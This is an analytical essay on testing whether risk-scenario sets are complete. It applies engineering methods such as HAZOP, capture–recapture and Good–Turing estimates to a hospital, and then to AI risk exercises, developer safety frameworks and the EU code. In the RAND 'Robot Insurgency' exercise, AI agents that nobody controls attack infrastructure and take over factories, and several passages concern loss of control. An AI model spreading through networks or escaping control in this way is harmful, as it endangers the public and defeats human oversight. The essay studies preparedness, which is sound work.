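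System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts from the idea that an accident can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, including the orders that go down and the information that comes back. For each order, they ask whether harm could follow if:

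- nobody gives it
- somebody gives it in the wrong circumstances
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong sequence
- it stops too soon or lasts too long

Finally, they ask why any of this might happen. The hospital's night manager might order the evacuation of intensive care too late because the fuel gauge is in the estates office, which is empty at night. Nothing has broken, so an analyst looking for broken parts could easily miss it. Analysts could usefully have asked the same questions about the order to shoot down a hijacked aircraft, which nobody in Richard Clarke's 1998 exercise knew how to obtain.

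Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP and fault trees rest on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete, partly because of computers and changes in people's work. In an early comparison, STPA's developers judged their own analysis of an aircraft collision-avoidance system more complete than a high-quality fault tree. This is encouraging, but an independent comparison would be more convincing. STPA also depends on its diagram, because analysts won't consider a controller they left out of it.

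### How many hazards each method found

In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (2014), Rae, Alexander and McDermid looked for evidence that quantitative risk assessment does what its users claim, and found very little. The Danish study is unusual because its team counted what each method added.

After HAZOP, the team did an action error analysis. For each of fifteen steps in the operating procedure, they asked what would happen if the operator made any of ten kinds of error, including acting too early, too late, on the wrong object or not at all. Then they went through a "hazard tree", a checklist based on about 2,000 accident reports, and finally the plant's safety officer made his own checks. The numbers of hazards below are approximate because the study gives only percentages and a total of about 200.

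| Methods used so far | Share of hazards found | Number of hazards |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | 35% | 70 |
| HAZOP and action error analysis | 99% | 198 |
| The same, with the hazard tree | 99.5% | 199 |
| The same, with the safety officer's checks | 100% | 200 |

HAZOP did badly mainly because the team had drawings but no operating procedures yet. The plant worked in batches, so a valve that should be open at one step should be closed at the next, and nobody could tell from a drawing that an operator might leave it open.

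The final figure is 100 per cent by definition, because the total includes only the hazards that the four methods found. The table also counts every hazard equally. Taylor and colleagues distinguish the share of hazards found from the share of expected loss those hazards represent. A team could find 199 of 200 hazards and miss the one that accounts for most of the risk.

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports a much better figure for HAZOP, which covered 89 per cent of hazards in Suokas's experiments. That figure excludes the kinds of hazard HAZOP is not meant to find, whereas the Danish total includes them. Anyone who quotes a percentage for a method should therefore also say which hazards were counted.

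The best-supported advice is to combine methods that use different information. Researchers who tried two methods on the same healthcare problems found important hazards with each, but the two lists had limited overlap. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) calls hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and warns that HAZOP does not guarantee completeness.

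### Two teams and the scenarios that both missed

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, tagging them, putting them back and fishing again. If half the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. This method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate how many possible scenarios there are, if two teams list them independently.

Suppose one team lists 40 scenarios and another lists 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all the scenarios there are, its 30 imply a total of 60. In general, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ scenarios on the two lists and *m* on both,

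estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The teams have found 50 different scenarios between them, so both have probably missed about ten.

This assumes that a scenario on the first team's list is no more likely than any other to be on the second team's. Shared training breaks that assumption. Suppose there are 100 scenarios, but both teams list only scenarios from a course that covered 60 of them. They can still produce lists of 40 and 30 with 20 in common. The estimate is still 60, but both teams have missed 50 scenarios rather than ten.

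The size of the error depends on how often both teams find the same scenarios. If the first team has a chance *p*₁ of finding a scenario, the second team has a chance *p*₂, and the chance that both find it is *p*₁₂, the estimate will be about *p*₁*p*₂ ÷ *p*₁₂ times the true total. In this example that is 0.4 × 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 0.6, so the estimate will be about 60% of the true total. Even teams with different training will find the same scenarios more often than by chance, because some scenarios are easier for everyone to think of.

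The estimate can also be too high. If the teams divide the plant between them, they will have few scenarios in common however thorough they are. They will also appear to have fewer in common than they do if whoever compares the lists doesn't notice that two entries describe the same scenario.

Caseley and colleagues applied the method to two contractors competing to supply equipment to Britain's Ministry of Defence. Independent safety auditors matched the contractors' hazard lists halfway through the competition and again at the end. The figures below leave out optional features that the ministry later dropped.

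| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on contractor 1's list | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards on contractor 2's list | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

The estimated number of missing hazards fell from about eleven to one. The lists had probably improved, but a different auditor matched the entries the second time, without seeing the first results, and some matches were hard to judge. For example, one contractor had written "human error" where the other had separate entries for stress, training and manuals.

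The two contractors worked from the same requirements, under the same safety standard, with similarly qualified staff. Caseley and colleagues treat these similarities as a reason for confidence in the results. The similarities make it fairer to compare the contractors, but they also make it more likely that both overlooked the same hazards. The count of one missing hazard is therefore best treated as a minimum.

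If two similar hospital teams consider the same range of emergencies and list mostly different scenarios, there are probably many more to find. Nearly identical lists are less reliable evidence that the set is complete, because the teams may just think alike. It would be better to have porters and night nurses write the second list, rather than another group of managers.

### Kinds of incident that have happened only once

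A hospital with a good incident log can make an estimate without a second team. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the war. To use the Good–Turing estimate, the planner sorts past incidents into kinds and counts the incidents that are the only one of their kind:

share of future incidents that will be of new kinds ≈ *n*₁ ÷ *n*

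where *n* is the number of incidents in the log and *n*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If the hospital has recorded 100 incidents and 12 of them are of kinds seen only once, about 12 per cent of future incidents will be of kinds that it has never recorded.

This works because an incident picked at random from the 100, and treated as if it hadn't happened yet, would be new only if none of the other 99 were of the same kind. That is true of 12 of the 100. The "everything else" category never has any past events, and the method gets around this by using events that were new when they happened. The estimate is rough, and with a log this short the true share could easily be 5 or 20 per cent.

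The estimate counts incidents but ignores how much harm they do. Suppose 12 of the next 100 incidents are of new kinds. One of those 12 is a flood that harms 400 patients, and each of the other 99 incidents harms one. The new kinds then make up 12 per cent of the incidents but about 82 per cent of the harm. This is the main drawback for a disaster planner, because a log of ordinary incidents may contain nothing like the event she fears most.

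The method also assumes that the future will resemble the period in the log. If the hospital replaces its paper drug charts with a computer system, there will be new ways for things to go wrong, and she can't estimate how many from the old incidents. The estimate also depends on how finely she sorts the incidents. Dividing "power cut" into "power cut in winter" and "power cut in summer" may turn one familiar kind into two rare ones and raise the estimate.

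Finally, a kind of incident can be new to the log but already covered by the scenario set. If the planner has already written a scenario for a burst oxygen pipe, the first burst pipe in the log will still raise the Good–Turing figure.

### Checking an old list against later incidents

A retrospective test directly measures how often a scenario set leaves something out. The tester takes a set with a known date, collects all the incidents that happened afterwards, and counts how many were in the set. The tester should first decide what counts as a match, as when scoring an exercise, or hindsight will make vague scenarios look better than they were.

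A set can get a perfect score and still be incomplete. If one incident in ten were of an unlisted kind, there would be about a 4 per cent chance that 30 incidents in a row were all on the list (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). So 30 successes make it unlikely that the set misses more than about a tenth of incidents, but they can't show that it misses only a hundredth.

Within months, as staff prepared and started up the Danish plant in November 1980, the team found about twenty hazards that nobody could have seen on the drawings. That reduced the share found at the desk to about 90 per cent (200 out of 220). One valve was the wrong way round, and several engineers had examined it several times without noticing because it "looked correct". Another hazard was a drain that would have splashed the operator with hot water.

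The most alarming problem was that a single electrical fault could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation vessel and release boiling methanol. The team had identified this danger during the design work, but its instruction for dealing with it was ambiguous, and the designers solved only part of the problem. A planner who counts only identified hazards would have scored this one as a success.

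Even 90 per cent may be too high, because that figure is right only if nothing remained to be found after the start-up. Taylor and colleagues called their work a "Half Term Report" and wanted several years of operation before judging the work.

A larger test gave worse results. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a databank. They judged that HAZOP and three other methods would have identified 55 per cent of the contributing factors. The share was 66 per cent for physical equipment, 49 per cent for human actions and 33 per cent for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and mistaken beliefs about the state of the plant were the hardest to identify.

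These figures may also overstate how well the methods work. Nobody had applied them to those plants before the incidents, so the evaluators, who already knew what had gone wrong, had to imagine what an analysis would have found.

Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, says its studies have missed scenarios usually because the client had not agreed to a study of start-up, shutdown and maintenance. It says 70 to 80 per cent of major accidents happen during such non-routine periods. The firm has an interest in blaming its clients, but the Danish and Finnish results support its advice to study these periods, since operating errors and maintenance were weak points in both.

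Retrospective tests work best for incidents that happen often. For rare disasters, as Rae and colleagues point out, a clean record means almost nothing.

### Missing branches that people don't notice

When there are no incidents to count, planners have to judge the size of "everything else". In *Fault Trees* (2012, first published as a paper in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people do this, using a fault tree of the reasons why a car might not start. Its seven main branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems".

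Some volunteers saw the full tree, while others saw one with three branches removed. All of them estimated the share of starting failures that belonged to each branch they saw. Anyone who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing share to "all other problems". The table shows how much of it people moved. The middle column is the total share that people with the full tree gave to "all other problems" and the three branches removed from the other tree.

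| Tree | Share that belonged in "all other problems" | Share that people put there |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | – | 7.8% |
| Without starting system, ignition and vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Without battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

Even when the list of causes omitted the battery, which is perhaps the first thing most drivers would think of, people attributed less than a quarter of failures to "all other problems". Experienced mechanics did better, but they raised their estimate for that category by only about half as much as they should have.

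Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found two reasons for this error. People judge how likely a category of causes is partly by how easily they can think of examples, and a fault tree helps them think only of the causes it lists. They were also unsure where particular causes belonged.

The planner's guess that everything else adds at most 0.003 a year to the hospital's risk is a judgement of this kind. The volunteers with incomplete trees underestimated "all other problems" by a factor of about three. They were judging problems with cars, not power cuts, so that factor may not apply to her guess. If it did, the true maximum would be 0.009 a year. The total, including the 0.004 from the listed scenarios, would then be as high as 0.013, and even a board with a limit of 0.01 could no longer be sure that the generators were safe where they are. An easy precaution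 is to ask a few colleagues for their own lists before they see hers.

### Putting limits on the remaining uncertainty

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain factor and each arrow shows that one factor affects the probability of another. A scenario is one combination of states of these factors, such as "severe storm, mains off, basement flooded". The network gives every combination a probability, and the risk is the total probability of the combinations that cause unacceptable harm.

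Tosoni and colleagues used ranges of probabilities instead of single values. Where experts disagreed, the team allowed any weighted average of the experts' figures. Where they had computer simulations, they calculated a range that narrows as the number of runs grows. They then used an optimisation program to find the lowest and highest total risk consistent with all the ranges.

A small example shows how this can help. The hospital's experts put the yearly chance of a severe storm between 0.05 and 0.1. They think that such a storm would cut the mains with a probability of 0.2 to 0.3, and that it would then also flood the basement with a probability of 0.1 to 0.4. The chance of losing both the mains and the generators to a storm therefore lies between

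0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001 and 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.012

Suppose the board will accept up to 0.005 a year from storms. It can't decide yet, but the planner can work out what to investigate. Better weather data might narrow the chance of a storm to between 0.05 and 0.06, but the upper figure would then be 0.0072, still above the limit. A survey of the drains might narrow the chance of a flood to between 0.1 and 0.15. That would lower the upper figure to 0.0045, and the board could leave the generators in the basement as far as storms are concerned.

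The calculation covers only the factors in the diagram. The planner can add a node for "other causes", but she has to get its upper limit from elsewhere, such as an incident log or a cap on the possible harm. If she judged the limit by looking at the diagram, she could make the same error as in the guesses about cars.

The arrows in a Bayesian network also can't form a loop, although real systems often contain them. For example, groundwater flows faster as it washes material away, and the faster flow washes away more. Analysts have to leave such a loop out or split it into separate time periods, and either choice can hide a process that speeds itself up.

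### When to stop adding scenarios

The board can stop looking for missing scenarios once the whole range of estimated risk lies on one side of the board's limit. Until then, the planner should compare another search with a defence that works whatever the cause.

If the hospital's board set a limit of 0.005 a year, the total of up to 0.013 could exceed it. Another workshop would cost £10,000. Judging by earlier ones, it might find scenarios that account for a tenth of the 0.009 from unlisted causes, and the hospital could perhaps prevent half of that, which would lower the risk by 0.00045. For £100,000, the hospital could instead install a connection for a hired generator, well above flood level. If this restored power in time in seven cases out of ten, the risk would fall by 0.0091, to 0.0039. That is about twice the workshop's reduction per pound, and it would bring the total below the limit.

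General defences need scenarios too, though fewer of them. A storm that floods the basement may also block the roads and keep the hired generator from arriving. If the connection worked in only half of cases, the risk would be 0.0065, still above the board's limit. So the planner should keep a few scenarios that each take away something different, and test the defence against them.

The estimate for the next workshop can mislead because it depends on how much earlier searches found. At the Danish plant, the hazard tree and the safety officer's checks each added only one hazard to those that the drawings could reveal. Anyone going by those counts would have stopped searching. But the counts were low because the team had exhausted its drawings, and engineers found about twenty more hazards when they examined the actual plant.

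Planners should therefore stop looking for scenarios only after at least one search with different people and different information finds nothing that would change the decision. This search need not take long. The hazard tree took three people twenty minutes, and walking round the hospital's basement with a plumber would take about an hour.

The decision to stop should also include conditions for starting again. One is new equipment, which the old incident log can't cover. Another is an incident that was not on the list, especially if the record is short. For a log of twenty incidents in which no kind appears exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which is certainly too low. A single incident of a new kind raises it to about 5 per cent.

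## The scenarios and exercises used for AI risk

People preparing for AI disasters have only a short record of past incidents, so they have to invent most of their scenarios. Think tanks and governments write some of them for exercises. The companies that build the most capable AI models also have scenario sets of a sort in their safety frameworks, which are their policies on which dangers they test for and how they will respond.

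### Four exercises and their findings

RAND, an American research institute, runs a series of tabletop exercises called Day After AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. RAND has run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. A session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen players hear the first part of a scenario, discuss what to do, and then hear how the situation has changed, usually for the worse.

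The table shows two scenarios from this series, a related European exercise and an older game.

| Exercise | Runs | Players | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 officials and analysts, acting as the US president's security advisers | AI that nobody controls attacks computer systems worldwide |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 officials, analysts and specialists | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic |
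| FlowGPT | 3 | 15–20 senior officials each time, acting as a cabinet | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | People acting as governments and technology companies | A race to build radically more powerful AI |

In Robot Insurgency, the players first hear that a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attack hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. A week later in the story, the players learn that the attackers were AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents have spread through networks around the world and are taking over factories.

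Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the incident. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If AI agents were responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The players also looked for steps that made sense either way, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening critical infrastructure defences.

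One of the main conclusions was that the government needs to identify attackers faster. The script partly led to this conclusion, because players who aren't told who attacked them will ask. The conflict between the two responses is more informative, because a government that guessed wrong in the first week could lose the cooperation it needed in the second week.

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those took part in the same run. The results are therefore better evidence of what informed people think a government would need than of how officials would behave.

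Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe Viral Uplift, in which a virus escapes and several governments and other groups also race to obtain weapons like it. The players had to decide whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would be just as useful in a natural pandemic.

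RAND's European branch ran the FlowGPT exercises with British and Canadian partners for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) explain in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that the fictional state had funded the company behind the model, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and harming a national asset. In the second half, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, which anyone could download and run and the government could not control.

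The officials spent time debating whether they were in a national crisis because they had no agreed threshold for one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had already pointed out that nobody had set clear thresholds for declaring an emergency when people lose control of an AI system. Setting them would cost little compared with replacing a power grid's computers.

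Intelligence Rising is a game about how a crisis might develop over several years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises almost 200 hours of play between 2020 and 2024. Several teams often reached the most powerful kind of AI at about the same time. When one bloc was ahead, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. Players constantly stole one another's models or methods, and they seldom cooperated unless a government forced them to.

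The game's three lead facilitators reported these patterns from memory, and they had become more worried about a race as they ran the game. The game also starts in race-like conditions, so its results can't show how likely a race is. They are better evidence of what people do once they believe they are in a race.

### Governments and companies rehearse

The US government held its first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024. More than fifty specialists from governments and companies spent four hours on it, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The organisers did not publish the scenario, so outsiders can't compare it with later events.

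More is known about a three-day exercise that NATO and Ukraine held in Bydgoszcz, Poland. FDD's *AI Is Outpacing NATO’s Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, describes how Ukrainian specialists played a hostile state, causing power cuts, floods and a banking failure in an imaginary country and spreading AI-generated messages to turn its people against their government. NATO's teams successfully defended critical infrastructure in two of three scenarios. A German officer who observed them said that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other", a problem that also appeared in several British pandemic exercises.

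*Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 war game in which members of the US House of Representatives discussed how to respond to AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. In this exercise, as in Bydgoszcz and the FlowGPT sessions, AI was a tool for human attackers, so the officials who took part did not practise dealing with AI that nobody controls.

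AI companies are also rehearsing, though they publish little about it. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers expect a large-scale disaster, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson said that its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. By Curi's account, the planning concentrates on the political aftermath and on educating members of Congress. That may be useful to the companies, but it won't help restore services after an attack.

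### What the players are told

The exercise documents only partly support the suspicion that all these scenarios feature a single AI system that suddenly goes wrong, with an obvious culprit and working telephones.

Few of the scenarios involve a single system. Robot Insurgency has many agents, Viral Uplift has several groups seeking weapons, and Intelligence Rising has at least four competing sides. FlowGPT begins with one model but adds another halfway through.

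In Robot Insurgency, people are already dead when the meeting begins, so it is clear that the crisis has started. The start was much less clear to the European officials. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Californian think tank IST, describes an exercise that opens with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. But even there, somebody has already decided that the intelligence deserves a meeting, so the players don't have to pick it out from thousands of harmless reports, just as the officials in Richard Clarke's 1998 exercise didn't have to find the hijacked Learjet.

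Players in Robot Insurgency don't know the culprit at first, which is a strength of the scenario, but the organisers tell them after a simulated week. A real investigation might take months, or never identify the culprit. Smith and colleagues suggest that players in future runs might have better tools for identifying an attacker. It would be at least as useful to try a run in which the players never find out who it was.

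The assumption that communications will keep working is the hardest to escape. Players in one of the four Robot Insurgency runs pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Yet players in every run recommended measures that required close coordination with companies and foreign governments. Even the group that spotted the problem could still talk across the table, so they never had to manage without a network. At Bydgoszcz, some players joined remotely and struggled to coordinate across time zones, which was more realistic, but the brief doesn't mention any loss of their own connections. The planners of Hurricane Pam also left communications for later.

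Players in every run of Robot Insurgency also wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. They were probably right, though, as with the hospital's lifts, only a live test would show which machines can be switched off and how long it takes.

### In defence of narrow scenarios

The designers don't claim that their scenarios will come true. Girven, who helped write the report on Viral Uplift, describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for governments to rely mainly on policy made in advance. They expect policy to develop through specific crises, so they give players some to practise on.

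On this view, a narrow scenario exposes problems that a broad one would hide. Officials asked to prepare for "a serious AI incident" can agree to share information, protect infrastructure and work with allies without giving anything up. The conflict between confronting China and asking for its help appeared only because the scenario made both look necessary. The European officials had to choose between protecting the public and protecting a company because the organisers had made the state the company's sponsor.

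This is a good defence of each exercise, but it doesn't show that the scenarios together cover enough. The details that make some problems visible in a scenario also leave others out. A scenario about a sudden cyberattack won't lead anyone to ask how to respond to harm that builds up over five years. RAND plans to compare results across its scenarios and look for preparations that help in several of them. That should identify some sensible investments, but a preparation that works in all of RAND's scenarios might still fail in one RAND hasn't written.

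### The risks that developers test for

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve of them did. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined all twelve for the non-profit SaferAI. Nine of the companies monitor between two and four broad types of risk, or "domains". The usual ones are:

- biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons
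- cyberattacks
- loss of control, often including AI that automates AI research
- harmful manipulation of people

A domain is much less specific than a scenario because it leaves out how the harm happens. Meta goes further than most by describing specific scenarios. In one, AI breaks into a well-defended company's network and steals its secrets without human help, for far less than criminals now charge. xAI lists five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon where AI might help.

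For some domains, developers also set a threshold at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's threshold for AI research is unusually precise. A model would cross it by producing a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. These thresholds work somewhat like a nuclear plant's design basis, in that a domain outside the framework has no threshold and no safeguards designed for it.

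Most developers don't explain how they chose their risk domains. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria, under which a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. But neither company explains why the risks it left out don't meet these criteria. The Canadian company Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and AI that acts or copies itself autonomously, because it thinks research on whether they would cause real harm is too immature.

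Requiring a risk to be measurable gives engineers something to test, but it can lead a company to leave out a danger just because nobody understands it yet.

### Scores for finding new risks

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. A score of 0 per cent means the framework doesn't mention a practice, and 100 per cent means it describes the practice to the highest standard. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed them for consistency.

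Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could make much of the improvement by adopting practices already in use.

All twelve companies, however, scored between 0 and 10 per cent on their processes for identifying risk domains that nobody has listed yet. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 hint that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, may reveal new risks. NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of them commits to searching for new ones.

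The scores measure what companies promise in one document, and a company may do more than it promises. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it because the practice was not in its framework. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest. Neither problem weakens the finding about new risks much, since no company, including G42, came close to a good score. It is reasonable to conclude that the companies had not committed to searching for new risks, but some may have searched anyway.

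The scores are also becoming dated. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, but the company released a new version in February 2026, so the old score doesn't indicate whether the new policy includes a search for unlisted risks.

### What the EU's code requires

European law gives developers a reason to search more widely. Companies can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the rules for general-purpose AI, or they can show it another way. The rules took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

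The code's safety section applies to models that pose "systemic" risks, meaning the most capable ones, which could cause harm on a very large scale. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must identify a model's risks before each major decision to release or update it. They then estimate how likely and severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and reduce it if not. They repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable.

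According to The Next Web, the four risks the Commission names are biological attack, loss of control, cyberattack and large-scale manipulation. These closely resemble the domains already in the companies' frameworks. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also requires developers to list other possible systemic risks, using evidence such as serious incidents and near misses, and to write scenarios for each risk they identify.

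This duty is stronger than any Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks. Its effect will depend on how hard companies search for new risks, because a developer could hold a short meeting, find none and record that it had searched. Regulators would need to see who took part, what information they used and which risks they rejected.

Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a 2026 meeting at which the Commission and companies that had signed the code discussed a different improvement, which would have developers estimate when their future models will exceed the highest risk levels. These forecasts could give regulators time to prepare for a more dangerous model, but only in domains where somebody has already defined the levels.

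## Judging the completeness of AI risk scenarios

A developer can name four domains of risk, forecast its models' progress in each, and still overlook a fifth. Engineers and statisticians developed methods of looking for such omissions while studying chemical plants, waste repositories and fish populations. Some of these methods suit AI with small changes, but others need conditions that AI doesn't meet.

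### How AI differs from a plant or a bank

A HAZOP team can ask what "reverse flow" would do because every pipe in a plant has a known purpose. But developers train a general-purpose AI model rather than assemble it, so they can't divide it into parts with known jobs. Customers also use the same model for poems, tax returns and software. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that this complexity and generality can strain methods like HAZOP.

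The guide words still work on the arrangements around the model, such as which networks it can reach, which tools it can use and who can stop it. A company decides these things, and they are as definite as a pipe, so an analyst can sensibly ask about "more access" or "a stop that comes too late".

The harm from an AI model depends on people and systems that its developer has never seen, whereas a bank supervisor can list a bank's loans. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) therefore calls capabilities sources of risk rather than risks. Besides the capability, a cyberattack needs a motivated attacker and a vulnerable target, and attackers change their methods when defenders block one. The AI can change too, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) compares the analyst's task to modelling a control system "whose logic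 could spontaneously rewrite itself".

Methods that count past events are the hardest to apply to AI, because severe incidents are few and the records are uneven. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones. A Good–Turing estimate from such a database would partly reflect which events journalists chose to cover.

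### Tenfold growth between yearly reviews

AI also changes faster than a power station or a loan book. The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months.

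| Time between reviews | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |
| 24 months | 102 times |

Suppose a planner writes a scenario in which AI can do eight hours of a criminal's work before the criminal has to step in. A crime that takes 80 hours of work then needs ten sessions, which gives the police several chances to notice him. A year later, the AI can do all 80 hours in one session. The scenario still describes the right crime, but most of the chances it assumed for interrupting that crime are gone.

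Ten times the task length doesn't mean ten times the risk. METR's tasks are largely about software, and a model that fails half the time may be of little use to someone who gets only one attempt. The trend could also slow or speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, task length would grow about a hundredfold in a year rather than tenfold.

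The scenarios in OpenAI's safety framework have already become outdated. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of its concerns were still theoretical. OpenAI had revised it in April 2025, so a revision alone doesn't guarantee that the scenarios are current.

Most of the 22 experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought that new evidence should prompt an update, rather than a fixed schedule alone. A much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of an important assumption would each be reason enough. This is sensible, but it relies on somebody noticing the evidence, and METR's researchers say that capabilities are getting harder to measure. A fixed review every three months would be a useful backstop. It may be hard to staff, since the workshop's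 participants feared that there are already too few people building risk models to keep up.

### A few scenarios give a lower bound

Analysts who quantify AI risk usually choose a few scenarios and estimate the risk from each. Jackson and colleagues worry that the total will be too low because the chosen scenarios may be a small part of what could happen. They suggest that many current estimates are lower bounds.

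An analyst might model the five most damaging kinds of AI-enabled cyberattack and expect each to cause $60 million of damage a year. The total is $300 million, below a regulator's limit of $1 billion. But if there are 45 smaller kinds that she hasn't modelled, at $20 million each, the true total is $1.2 billion, which is over the limit and four times her estimate.

As with the hospital's generators, a lower bound on risk that exceeds the limit is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but one below the limit doesn't show that the system is safe. Jackson and colleagues point out that such an estimate can still help a company compare safeguards or find the most important route to harm. They add that there are no objective criteria for a "sufficient" set of scenarios, even in cybersecurity, where analysts have good catalogues of attack methods.

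The decision-based test of completeness is also hard to apply because developers rarely state how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining this limit, and that they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Until a company says what would change its decision, nobody can judge whether its omissions are small enough to ignore.

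The experts disagreed about how to divide their effort between adding scenarios and making them more detailed. A detailed model can show which step of an attack is hardest, and so where a defence would do most good, but it needs far more information. A model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten quantities has 45. Most modellers assume that the quantities are unrelated, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. French engineers made a similar mistake at Blayais when they planned for a storm surge without including waves.

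Many participants doubted that the available data justify so much detail. Murray, a lead contributor to the paper, had developed a method that models selected scenarios step by step, and Jackson had developed one that uses Bayesian networks. Both therefore had reasons to defend elaborate models, which makes their account of the weaknesses more credible.

### Starting from the system instead of a scenario

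Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Instead of choosing scenarios, they divide everything that might matter about an AI system into four categories of "aspects":

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biology or human psychology
- affordances, meaning the tools, connections and surroundings that let the system act
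- impact domains, the parts of society or nature where harm would occur

Each category is divided into groups, groups into aspects, aspects into clusters of hazards, and clusters into single hazards. The taxonomy is meant to cover the categories, groups and aspects comprehensively. The clusters and hazards it lists are only examples, and assessors have to add their own for the system they are assessing.

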